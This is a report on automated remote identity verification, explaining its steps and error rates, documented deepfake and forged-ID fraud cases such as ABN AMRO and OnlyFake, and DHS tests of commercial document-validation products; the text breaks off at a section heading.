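# Attacks on automated identity verification and what they show about testing deployed models

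## What does an automated identity check do, and how are its errors counted?

An organisation uses remote identity verification to check over the internet that an identity document is genuine and that the applicant is the person it names. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card with a phone and then takes a selfie. Software examines both pictures and compares the faces. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) lists banking, government benefits and border control among the services that now require this check as standard.

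AI developers also use automated identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people may have to show a government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities of its model Claude. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar requirement for some of its models. For Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users models with fewer refusals on cybersecurity work, OpenAI also asks individuals for a hardware security key and reviews their applications. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The error rate of face-and-document checks therefore affects who can use a restricted model, as well as who can open a bank account.

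### From the camera to the decision

An applicant who wants to open a bank account from home starts the bank's app and photographs her identity card. She uses her own phone, in a room and light that the bank doesn't control. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a remote check partly by the provider's lack of control over the location and the device. The rest of the check therefore depends on pictures from equipment that an attacker could own.

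If the card has a contactless chip, the phone may read that as well. The chip can hold a facial image and data that the issuing state has signed, so software can confirm cryptographically that nobody has altered them. Often the software has only the photograph of the card. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI), reports that some countries' laws restrict chip reading. Most systems still use character recognition to extract the printed details, and poor light or focus easily causes errors.

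The pictures usually go to a verification vendor, a company that the bank pays to judge them. The vendor's software starts with document validation, checking that the card has the right format for its type, shows the expected security features, bears no signs of tampering and has not expired. If the card has a machine-readable zone or a barcode, the software compares it with the printed text. The software has less information than a clerk at a counter would. Issuers designed identity documents to be held and inspected, and ANSSI and BSI point out that a remote check cannot sufficiently test raised surfaces, microprint or the response to ultraviolet and infrared light.

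Next the applicant takes her selfie. The app finds her face, waits until it is centred and large enough, and captures the image. The vendor then runs liveness detection, software that judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive detection, which examines an image or video after capture, from active detection, which asks the user to do something in real time, such as blink or move the head.

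Face comparison is the step that connects the woman to the card. An algorithm scores how similar her selfie is to the portrait on the card (or in the chip), and a score above a set threshold counts as a match.

The vendor or the bank then looks up the name, birth date and document number in records to check that they belong to a real person. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish authoritative sources, meaning the issuer or a service with direct access to the issuer's data, from credible sources, which hold information traceable to an issuer or correlated across several sources. A state motor vehicle department, for example, is authoritative for a driving licence. The guidelines also require a search of death records, because a dead person's details can otherwise pass as a living applicant's. The records lookup can come earlier, and NIST's example workflow puts it next to document validation.

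Finally, the bank combines the results under its own rules and accepts the applicant, rejects her, lets her try again or passes the case to a person. If she succeeds, under NIST's guidelines the provider sends a notice to an address or phone number it has already validated, so that the real owner of the identity hears about the account even if someone else opened it.

Organisations and their identity-check vendors divide the work in different ways. Anthropic says its vendor, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona may use the data and how long it keeps them, and can look at the records when it reviews an appeal. NIST's guidelines go further and require the organisation that relies on a check to review the provider's fraud controls periodically and adjust thresholds. Under that approach, a bank that buys a check is still responsible for choosing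 how strict it should be.

Sources use different terms. NIST calls the whole process identity proofing and divides it into resolution (collecting enough information to single out one person), validation (confirming the document and the details), verification (linking the applicant to them) and enrolment (opening the account). In this report, "identity verification" means the whole process.

### Where attacks enter

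In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen, a mask or a forged card. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images or video into the system after the point where the camera should have captured them. ANSSI and BSI show both attacks on one diagram of the process, and both can target the face or the document. For example, a forger can hold a counterfeit card up to the phone, or create one in software and submit the image.

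The distinction concerns only where the attack enters the system. A deepfake, an image or video of a face that a machine-learning model has made or altered, can be shown to the camera on a screen or supplied as a file in place of the camera's output. The route affects what evidence the defender has. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that a presented forgery passes through a real lens and sensor, which leave traces of the printing or the screen, whereas an injected image may carry none. The survey also covers attacks further downstream, on the scores, the logs and the answer sent back to the bank. These are ordinary break-ins, which conventional computer security deals with.

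The attacker's goal matters as much as the method, because it affects which steps of the check matter most. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* separates impersonation, where the attacker poses as a real individual, from false representation, which includes inventing a person, usually called synthetic identity fraud.

If a thief applies with a stolen, genuine passport, document validation should pass it and the record lookup should find a matching entry, because both the passport and the victim are real. Only liveness detection and face comparison can stop the thief. If someone applies as an invented person, using a forged card that shows their own face, liveness detection and face comparison will correctly find a live person who matches the portrait, so document validation and the record lookup have to catch the fraud. NIST assigns its countermeasures in roughly this way, and where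 it lists face comparison as a remedy for invented identities, it specifies comparison with a document that has already passed validation.

In another kind of attack, the attacker persuades a real person to complete the check, perhaps by posing as an employer who needs proof of identity, and then takes over the result. No step in the process is designed to detect this, since the document, face and records are all genuine. NIST classifies it as social engineering, and most of its remedies are outside the image analysis: trained staff who look for signs of coercion, warnings to users, and the notice sent to a validated address.

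### The error rates

Each step can wrongly accept or wrongly refuse, and each has its own pair of error rates. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness detection, defines the rates for that step. It calls liveness detection "presentation attack detection" (PAD) and uses "bona fide" for genuine. Temoshok and colleagues define the rates for documents.

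| Rate | Step | Counted among | Share that the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document false accept rate (DFAR) | Document validation | Fraudulent documents processed | judges valid |
| Document false reject rate (DFRR) | Document validation | Genuine documents processed | judges invalid |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Liveness detection | Attack presentations using one kind of attack instrument | classifies as genuine |
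| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Liveness detection | Genuine presentations | classifies as attacks |
| False match rate (FMR) | Face comparison | Comparisons of two different people | matches |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Face comparison | Comparisons of a person with themselves | fails to match |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Liveness detection and face comparison together | Impostor attack presentations using one kind of attack instrument | accepts |

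The technical names for identity-check errors are clumsy, but they are clearer than "false positive", which means different things in different tests. In liveness testing, a false positive is a genuine user whom the software flags as an attack, while in face comparison it is usually a wrong match, which lets an impostor in. A vendor who advertises a low false positive rate could mean either.

IAPAR and APCER are also easy to confuse. In a test of 100 attempts with one type of mask, suppose liveness detection classifies 20 as live faces. The APCER is then 20%. If face comparison matches only 7 of those 20 to the portrait on the document, the whole system has accepted 7 of the 100 attacks, and the IAPAR is 7%. The IAPAR is the rate that matters to the bank, provided that the masks in the test were as good a likeness as a determined impostor's would be.

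Unlike either of these, FMR measures how often the algorithm confuses two people, typically in tests where nobody is trying to deceive it. ISO/IEC points out that many biometric tests assume cooperative subjects, whereas attackers look for any weakness to exploit. An FMR of 1 in 10,000 means that a stranger who simply holds up someone else's passport will rarely match, but it doesn't estimate how often a stranger wearing a mask of the passport's owner would match.

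The standard has testers calculate APCER and IAPAR separately for each kind of attack instrument, because an average over kinds can hide a weakness that a security team needs to know about. In the standard's example, two systems face ten kinds of attack. The first detects nine kinds every time and always misses the tenth, while the second detects 85% of each kind. The first has the higher overall detection rate, at 90% of all attempts against 85%, but an attacker who finds out about the tenth kind can get past it every time.

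According to the standard, an APCER above zero shows only that an attack instrument can work. A more skilled tester might get a higher rate, and the result for one set of instruments may not apply to another. The standard also covers only attacks presented to the capture device, so a system can have a very low APCER without having been tested against injected video.

Smaller counting conventions also affect the error rates. DFAR and DFRR include only documents that the system processed, so a card too blurred to yield a verdict counts in neither. But when liveness detection returns no answer for a genuine user's selfie, Howard and colleagues count it as a refusal. That seems fairer from the applicant's side, since she doesn't get her account whether the system refuses her or returns no answer.

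### Moving the threshold

Liveness detection and face comparison typically produce a score, and document validation can too. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the minimum score the system accepts. Genuine applicants tend to score higher than attackers, but the two groups overlap because some genuine applicants have worn cards or poor lighting and some attackers are skilled. Raising the threshold refuses more people from both groups, and lowering it admits more from both. Unless the two groups' scores separate completely, any threshold will refuse some genuine applicants, accept some attackers, or do both. Only a better system or better pictures can separate the scores further.

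One error rate is therefore nearly useless on its own, because any system can reach an APCER of zero by refusing everybody. So testers fix one error rate and measure the other. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that in one test the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set vendors a target BPCER of 1% and then measured how many attacks got through.

Document checks show the same tension. In a later DHS test of seven document validation systems, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one vendor met the target for false acceptance and a different one met the target for false rejection. Biometric Update reported that Incode's system wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones. These two rates don't show how the system would perform at a stricter setting. It might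 catch most of the forgeries while rejecting a few more genuine documents, or it might be unable to tell the two apart at any setting.

The error rate at a given threshold can also change with the conditions. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive liveness systems that vendors had configured for a BPCER of 1%. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone. They took some pictures in an enclosure with office lighting and a staff member giving guidance, and some in the same enclosure in near darkness. Volunteers took others by themselves, using an app in good light. The researchers then checked whether each system's worst BPCER across the three phones stayed below 3%.

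Seven of the nine did with office lighting, four did when volunteers used the app alone, and only one did in low light. One system refused no genuine users in office light but 66% of them in low light on one of the phones. A statistical model fitted to all the results estimates that the typical system refuses 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% with the unassisted app and 5.4% in low light. The study did not measure attacks, so it doesn't show whether the systems also became better or worse at catching impostors in low light. It does show that a vendor's "1%" depends on the room, the phone and the presence of a helper as well as the system's setting, and only the setting is the same for the bank's customers.

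### What the rates mean for 100,000 applicants

Error rates are measured separately for attackers and genuine applicants. A bank receives applications from both, so the share of its acceptances and rejections that are wrong also depends a good deal on the proportion of applicants who are attackers.

Suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 1,000 (1%) are attackers and 99,000 are genuine applicants. The system accepts 7% of attacks and refuses 5% of genuine applicants. The 7% is the maximum IAPAR that NIST's guidelines allow, and the 5% is close to what Howard and colleagues' model predicts for liveness detection alone in low light. Several checks with low error rates can also add up to about 5%. If document validation and liveness detection each wrongly refuse 2% of genuine applicants, face comparison refuses 1%, and the errors are independent, then 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 95%, pass all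 three.

Of the 1,000 attackers, the system passes 70 and refuses 930. Of the 99,000 genuine applicants, it refuses 4,950. About 84% of its 5,880 refusals are therefore mistakes. The system is right about 93% of attackers and 95% of genuine applicants, but a person it refuses is probably genuine because there are 99 times as many genuine applicants as attackers.

This result depends heavily on the share of applicants who are attackers. With the same error rates, about a third of refusals would be mistakes if attackers were 10% of applicants, and 98% would be mistakes if they were 0.1%. A bank seldom knows this share. It can count its refusals but cannot tell from the count which were correct, and the 70 attackers who passed look like customers until something goes wrong. Live operation alone therefore cannot provide an APCER or an IAPAR, because measuring either requires someone to attack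 the system on purpose and record the results.

The table below shows how the error counts change when the bank moves the threshold. The middle row is the example just given. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same system at a lower and a higher threshold, again with 1,000 attackers among 100,000 applicants.

| Setting | Attacks accepted | Genuine applicants refused | Attackers who pass | Genuine people refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
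|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 1% | 200 | 990 | 55% |
| Middle | 7% | 5% | 70 | 4,950 | 84% |
| Strict | 1% | 15% | 10 | 14,850 | 94% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one keeps out 130 more attackers and turns away 3,960 more honest people, about 30 for each attacker. Moving to the next setting keeps out only 60 more attackers and turns away another 9,900 honest people, or 165 for each attacker. Whether a stricter setting is worth it depends on what an attacker can do once inside and what happens to the people refused. It is easier to justify for access to a model with reduced safeguards than for an account with a low spending limit. The options after a refusal also vary by company. Anthropic offers several attempts and then a form for requesting human review. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result, though some users may get a retry or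 an appeal.

When applicants can retry, the error rate per applicant differs from the rate per attempt. If everyone gets three attempts and each is independent, only about 12 of the 99,000 genuine applicants fail all three, but 196 of the 1,000 attackers get in, up from 70 with a single attempt. Real attempts are not independent. Someone with a scratched card in a dark room is likely to fail again for the same reason, so retries help fewer genuine applicants than this calculation suggests. They also help attackers less if they repeat an identical attempt, but attackers who change something after each refusal may succeed more often than the calculation suggests.

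## Which attacks on deployed systems are on record, and how good is the evidence?

Most of what the public knows about successful attacks on identity checks comes from attacks that were later detected. An accepted impostor looks like any other customer until the attacker makes a mistake, the account shows unusual activity, or a victim complains. The public record is therefore thin, consisting of a few criminal cases, a US Treasury alert based largely on banks' own reports, a journalist's test, and many statistics from companies that sell detection software.

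### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

The clearest case of doctored selfies passing a bank's deployed identity check comes from Amsterdam. In 2025 a man opened 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS. The bank asked applicants to submit a photo ID and take a selfie.

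DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) covers a court hearing in March 2026. It reports that some of the identity documents came from social media and others from people who enquired about a flat advertised for rent in Amsterdam and sent copies of their ID for "verification". Because the names belonged to real people, the selfie was probably the main obstacle to opening the accounts.

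Accounts of the false selfies differ. Prosecutors described doctored images of the man's own face, according to DutchNews.nl. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report of the verdict, describes edited photos of existing people. Both could be true if he blended his face with those of his victims, but the difference affects which checks failed. If the selfies looked like the victims, face comparison worked, but the bank failed to detect that the pictures were fake. If they still looked like him, face comparison failed as well. The charges also included forging documents, so he may have altered the portraits on the IDs, in which case document validation failed too. It is also unclear from the hearing report whether he showed the images to a camera or injected them, and whether the bank ran liveness detection.

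The fraud came to light when one application mistakenly combined a woman's ID with a man's selfie. ABN AMRO then investigated and found the other accounts.

The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had produced the images after taking over his computer remotely. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. On 17 June 2026 the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as prosecutors had asked. It also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). In March prosecutors had sought €6,240.

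The compensation the court ordered him to pay the bank works out at about €280 per account. But criminals used some of the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money. Those victims' losses may be much larger.

The check's error rate also cannot be calculated from this case, because the number of times the man failed is not public. He succeeded 47 times over a period of months. The check accepted 94% of his attacks if he made 50 applications, but less than 1% if he made 5,000. A security team would draw very different conclusions from those two rates.

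### OnlyFake and the trade in ready-made fakes

The Amsterdam man collected other people's documents, whereas OnlyFake, a website that operated from about 2021 to 2024, sold pictures of documents that had never existed. Its Ukrainian operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, called the case one of the first brought over digital fake IDs.

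Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could order driving licences for all 50 US states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. They chose whether the picture looked like a scan or a photograph of a document lying on a table. The site sold packages of up to 1,000 documents at a discount. Prosecutors put the minimum total output at about 10,000 documents.

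News coverage often describes OnlyFake as an AI service, and the site advertised "neural networks", but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI. Nazarenko told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he started by editing passports by hand, and that a single good one could take him a week. He then made templates, built a website that filled them with whatever details a customer entered, and added generative AI only later, when it became widely available. Much of the gain in speed therefore seems to have come from ordinary automation. Some of the 10,000 documents he admitted selling involved AI, but nobody has published how many.

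OnlyFake's revenue suggests that the true number of documents was well above 10,000. At the site's usual price of $15, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000. Prosecutors say OnlyFake received at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as its proceeds, which would mean 80,000 documents at $15 each. Bulk discounts would make that estimate higher, while higher prices in the early years or a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency would make it lower. The 10,000 figure is best read as the number that prosecutors were confident they could support.

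It is also a count of documents made, and the number of accounts opened with them could be very different. Some buyers may never have used their documents, and others may have failed every check they tried. A single image could also have opened accounts at several companies. Prosecutors say the fakes allowed customers to get around identity checks and launder money, but their announcement doesn't include the number of accounts or an estimate of losses. Cox adds that the users included North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, which suggests that banks weren't the only organisations exposed.

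The best public evidence that an OnlyFake picture could pass a real identity check is 404 Media's 2024 article *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. A reporter bought fake IDs from OnlyFake and used one to pass identity verification at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. 404 Media later reported that the site went offline after the article appeared.

This was one success at one company, so it proves that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked. It is also unclear which part of the check failed. Biometric Update reported that the chief technology officer of Jumio, a verification vendor that allegedly supplied part of OKX's security, blamed the exchange's own infrastructure, while OKX said that it was investigating. The vendor's software might have judged the fake genuine, it might have raised a doubt and the exchange's rules let the applicant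 through anyway, or the picture might never have gone through a full document check. An outsider who sees only "accepted" on the screen can't tell which of these happened.

Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but the judge decided that the year he had already spent in custody was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

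The trade continued after OnlyFake closed. The site had inspired copycats, and Cox reports that the FBI shut down some of its competitors. These sites let more people commit the fraud, because a buyer no longer needs the skill or the days of work it used to take to make a convincing document. A customer with a spreadsheet of names could order hundreds of documents at once, so an attacker could still succeed if most of them were refused.

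Less is known about the market for software that replaces a camera's picture with prepared video, a technique explained in a later section. US Treasury officials have warned banks about webcam add-ons that can play previously generated video in place of a live feed. But neither their warning nor the OnlyFake case shows how many people buy or use such software.

### What banks tell the US Treasury

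Each prosecution shows only what one person did. The best official source covering many institutions is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) said that reports of suspected deepfakes began increasing in 2023 and continued to increase in 2024.

Banks told the office that criminals had used generative AI to alter pictures of real driving licences, passports and passport cards, or to create entirely synthetic ones. Criminals also combined generated images with stolen or invented personal details to create false identities.

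Some of these attempts worked. FinCEN found that criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-made, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other crimes. These included cheque and credit card fraud, loan fraud, false unemployment claims and scams that trick victims into authorising a payment. Some were funnel accounts, which collect deposits made in many places. In the Amsterdam case, too, the false accounts were used to defraud other people. Counting only the money stolen from the bank that ran the identity check will therefore usually miss most of the harm.

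According to the alert, banks often found the fakes by going back over the documents a customer had submitted when opening the account. An investigator might search the web for the portrait, for example, and find it in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. In other cases, someone looked at the ID again only after noticing suspicious activity, such as money moving rapidly through a new account or being withdrawn as soon as it arrived, or several similar accounts that seemed to be coordinated.

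In each of these cases the original check had already accepted the customer, so banks have missed fakes beyond the two cases described above. But the number they find later is a poor guide to the number they missed, because they choose accounts to re-examine largely when something seems wrong. A fraudster who leaves an account quiet for a year, or uses it for small, regular payments, is less likely to be re-examined. If banks re-examined accounts at random, they could estimate how many fakes had got in, though they would still miss any that a second look can't recognise.

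FinCEN's evidence has a clear advantage over most other claims about deepfakes because it comes from banks, which are legally required to report suspicious activity and don't sell products to prevent it. But the banks often could not prove their suspicion that AI was used, and a skilled forger can produce much the same image with editing software, as Nazarenko did for years.

Greater awareness could also account for part of the increase. An analyst might have reported an odd portrait as a forged ID in 2021 but as a deepfake in 2024, after two years of news about generative AI. The alert will strengthen this effect, because in it FinCEN asks banks to include a specific key term in future reports. This will make cases easier to count but will also raise the count. FinCEN did not quantify the increase, which seems wise.

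FinCEN also uses the word "deepfake" broadly, for audio and text as well as faces. Its alert discusses criminals who imitate a relative's voice or pose as a company executive to get a payment approved. Those frauds are serious, but they don't involve an identity check of the kind described here. A total for "deepfake fraud" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it involves opening accounts.

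### Why vendors' figures are hard to use

Verification vendors publish far more numbers than prosecutors or regulators do. Their figures could be the best available because they see a great many applications. But a vendor can count only the attacks it detects, so a report of few or no deepfakes may mean that its software missed them.

Entrust, a company that sells identity verification, has reported a 165% rise in deepfake detections. Attacks may not have risen by the same amount, because detections also increase when the software catches a larger share of attacks or mistakenly flags more genuine applicants.

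The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In the first year, a vendor faces 1,000 attacks and catches 400 (40%). In each version of the second year, it catches 1,060, an increase of 165%.

| Scenario | Attacks | Share caught | Genuine applicants flagged | Detections | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 40% | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| More attacks | 2,650 | 40% | 0 | 1,060 | 1,590 |
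| Better detection, some more attacks | 1,325 | 80% | 0 | 1,060 | 265 |
| More false alarms | 1,000 | 40% | 660 | 1,060 | 600 |

If only the number of attacks changed, 1,590 now get through, up from 600. If the software became twice as good, attacks rose by about a third and the number that get through fell by more than half. In the last row, the only change is that the software wrongly flags more genuine applicants. Flagging just 0.7% of 99,000 genuine applicants would produce the whole increase. The same headline is therefore consistent with a security problem that is getting much worse, improving, or unchanged.

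A vendor that signs up more banks will also see more attacks, even if each bank receives as many as before. Dividing by the number of checks helps, unless the new customers (cryptocurrency exchanges, say) attract more fraud than the old ones. An attacker who submits a deepfake 20 times and fails each time may add 20 detections to the total, while one who succeeds at the first attempt adds none. A vendor that starts labelling altered photos as deepfakes will report a rise even if criminals are doing nothing different.

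A company that improves its software and then reports how much it caught is telling the truth about its own work. But it has a commercial reason to interpret a rise in detections as a rise in attacks, and customers can rarely check that interpretation. Vendors could partly correct for this by running the new software on the previous year's stored images, so that the same detector judged both years. This would remove much of the effect of better detection, though privacy rules may limit how long vendors can keep the images. It would still miss fakes that neither version can recognise.

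Vendors' figures are better evidence that a kind of attack exists than of how common it is. If a company confirms that it has seen a new kind of false document, its customers have good reason to test for it, whatever percentage the press release gives.

### Which claims about scale hold up

People have defeated identity checks in live use more than once. The Amsterdam conviction establishes this for a large bank, and FinCEN's alert indicates that it has happened at other institutions. Chinese prosecutors have also brought cases over tax invoices and bank accounts that people obtained by defeating face checks. The Amsterdam case is also evidence that one person can repeat a successful attack dozens of times before anybody notices. ABN AMRO's check doesn't seem to have linked the applications until one of them was absurd. For a bank, that is arguably more worrying than any single false acceptance,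 because a method that works against an automated check may keep working until someone changes the check.

The claim that convincing fakes have become cheap and easy to buy is also well supported, by a guilty plea, a published price and a journalist's purchases. The size of the market is much less certain. OnlyFake advertised that it could generate up to 20,000 documents a day, while prosecutors attribute at least 10,000 in total to about three years of its business. The advertised figure is a seller's boast about capacity and shouldn't be used to estimate how many fakes are in circulation.

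Attacks are probably increasing. Banks report more of them, vendors detect more of them, and the cost of making a fake has fallen, which would normally lead to more attempts. These signs are not fully independent, because growing attention to AI would raise both the banks' reports and the vendors' counts, though it would not explain the fall in cost. The evidence cannot support an estimate of how fast attacks are increasing. Claims that deepfake attacks have doubled or tripled in a year mostly rely on counts of detections, which are a poor measure of attacks, as the table above shows.

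Claims about what share of identity fraud involves AI, or how much money that fraud costs, have even less support. In the criminal cases, the €13,000 is compensation to one bank and the $1.2 million is a seller's income, so adding them would make no sense, and neither includes what the victims of the later frauds lost. To measure the share, investigators would have to establish how each fake was made, and they often have little reason to, because a prosecutor needs to prove that a document is false but doesn't need to prove which software produced it.

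A $15 picture from OnlyFake passed an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Looking back in 2026, Cox wrote that the site threatened the entire idea of financial institutions knowing who their customers are. The concern is reasonable, but one success doesn't prove that remote identity checks no longer work or show how well they perform in general. Nearly all the known cases are successes because those get investigated, prosecuted and written about. Criminals do not publish their failures, and a reporter whose fake ID was refused would have had less of a story. Only a deliberate test with documents already known to be forged can show how often forgeries pass.

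## How well do automated checks recognise forged documents?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has twice tested commercial products on cards known to be genuine or forged, and universities and vendors have held competitions using images of identity cards. The results vary widely. In the latest DHS test, one product caught more than 99% of the forgeries, while another did worse than guessing. This is partly because a photograph alone gives software little information to work with.

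### What a photograph of a card can reveal

Genuine cards of the same type are nearly identical apart from the holder's details. Issuers fix the position of each field and use standard fonts, so software can measure how far a submitted card departs from the template. Das and colleagues describe the usual mistakes in hand-edited fields, such as the wrong font weight, uneven spacing or a break in the pattern behind the text.

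Automated checks also compare the details on a document with each other. If a forger changes the printed date of birth on a licence but not the barcode, the two will conflict. The comparison is less effective against someone who makes a whole card from one set of invented details, because they can make everything on it consistent unless the issuer has signed the data cryptographically.

A replaced portrait can leave a visible edge or inconsistent lighting. Because the new face came from a different photograph, its noise, the faint random variation that a sensor adds to every picture, can also differ from that of the rest of the image.

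Other traces show that the camera photographed a copy. A screen produces moiré, a wavy interference pattern between its pixels and the camera's, and a printer leaves a fine pattern of dots. These patterns can expose a copy even when all its text is correct, though an injected image may have neither.

AI-edited text can contain mistakes. Das and colleagues evaluated 200 attempts by image models to fill in text on identity documents. The models reproduced the script correctly in 98% of the English fields, but in only 12% of the Chinese fields and 6% of the Bengali ones. A garbled name is good evidence of forgery, but it will probably become less common as models get better at writing scripts such as Chinese.

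Many of a card's physical security features are harder to check. NIST lists these features and how to inspect each one. A single photograph can show some of them, such as a ghost image (a faint second copy of the portrait) or printing whose colour shifts gradually along a line. Others require tilting the card, because a hologram changes as the card moves and some laser-engraved images are visible only from certain angles. Most US state driving licences and ID cards have at least one hologram, but a still photograph can show only that something shiny is in the right place. The French and German cybersecurity agencies pointed out that raised lettering, microprint and ultraviolet ink mostly can't be checked either.

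Video can show how a hologram changes as a card is tilted. Pouliquen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents*, check these changes across video frames and test their method against several kinds of fraud. A bank using this method would have to ask applicants to tilt the card in front of the camera, which takes longer and adds a step that honest applicants can fail.

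Some services don't seem to use even the evidence in a still photograph. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined 15 providers of age checks for adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Eight let users upload an identity document, and some of these accepted deliberately obvious fakes, even as screen captures. An age check needs only a date of birth, so these providers may have built software to read documents without adding a way to authenticate them. Banks have stronger reasons to look for forgeries, and their suppliers at least claim that their products do so.

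### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The best public evidence on commercial products comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a programme of the DHS Science and Technology Directorate. It took place at the Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro, a laboratory for simulating real-world conditions, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally*. Testing ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement from one of the vendors. Separate tracks covered document validation, face comparison and liveness detection.

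Seven vendors entered the document track, and DHS published their results under numbers instead of names. It measured how often each system accepted forged documents (DFAR), how often it rejected genuine ones (DFRR), and how reliably it ran (system error rate). For each rate, DHS set a pass mark and a stricter goal. The pass mark was 10%, according to Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*. The results imply that the goal was between 0.88% and 5.7% for DFAR and between 0.6% and 3.15% for DFRR.

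Two vendors later identified themselves, Microblink as System 6 and Incode as System 5. The table shows the rates that Biometric Update reported and, for the other systems, results inferred from its counts of passes and failures.

| System | Forged documents accepted (DFAR) | Genuine documents refused (DFRR) | System errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 0.88%, met the goal | 3.15%, passed | 0%, met the goal |
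| 5 (Incode) | 13.79%, failed | 0.6%, met the goal | 0.03%, met the goal |
| 3 | Just under 5.7%, passed | Failed | Failed |
| 4 | Over 10%, failed | Over 97%, failed | Passed |
| The other three | All failed | One passed, two failed | All passed |

Five of the seven systems therefore accepted too many forgeries to pass, and four refused too many genuine documents. Three failed on both measures, and only Microblink's system passed on every measure. Biometric Update called most of the systems "disastrously ineffective" in its headline, which is fair for several of them. But the same test shows that software can catch more than 99% of a large set of forgeries while refusing about 3% of genuine cards.

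System 4 was more likely to accept a forged card than a genuine one. A program that accepted documents at random would have a DFAR and a DFRR that add up to 100%. If it accepted 10% of everything, for example, it would accept 10% of forgeries and refuse 90% of genuine cards. System 4's rates add up to more than 107%. A faulty set-up seems more likely than a product that bad, but the vendor is anonymous. Microblink says that nearly half the systems performed no better than chance, which would be three of the seven, the same number that missed both pass marks.

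System 3's DFAR of 5.7% may reflect only the easier part of the test set. DFAR leaves out documents that a system fails to process, and System 3 was the only one to miss the pass mark for system errors.

The choice between the two named products depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose, as before, that a bank has 99,000 genuine applicants and 1,000 attackers, and that all the attackers use forgeries like those in the test. At the settings DHS tested, Microblink's system would accept about 9 forgeries and refuse about 3,120 genuine documents. Incode's would accept about 138 forgeries and refuse about 590 genuine documents. Microblink's system would therefore keep out about 129 more forgers but turn away about 2,500 more honest people, or roughly 20 for each additional forger kept out. A bank that could cheaply send refused applicants to a human reviewer would probably prefer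 Microblink's, but it should first ask Incode for results at a stricter threshold.

Vendors' accounts of RIVR are not a safe substitute for the measured rates. Incode's system missed both the goal for DFAR and the looser pass mark, but the company says that it identified fraudulent documents "at the rates required by the program goals".

The composition of the test set is less clear than the results. Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, along with thousands of fraudulent ones, all photographed with several kinds of smartphone. Its webinar announcement refers to 24 states, which is consistent if it counted Washington as a state. Biometric Update, however, mentions only Maryland and California. Most likely, 24 jurisdictions issued the genuine cards and Biometric Update named two of them, but the higher figure comes from Microblink, the vendor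 that did best. Neither account includes a breakdown by state, which matters because results based mostly on Maryland licences would be a poor guide for a bank in Texas.

The forgeries came through a laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, a DHS agency. They were apparently physical cards, since testers photographed them with phones. OnlyFake sold finished images that a customer could upload without having a card, so a DFAR of 0.88% on physical forgeries may not apply to those images.

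### The 2023 test and its unpublished results

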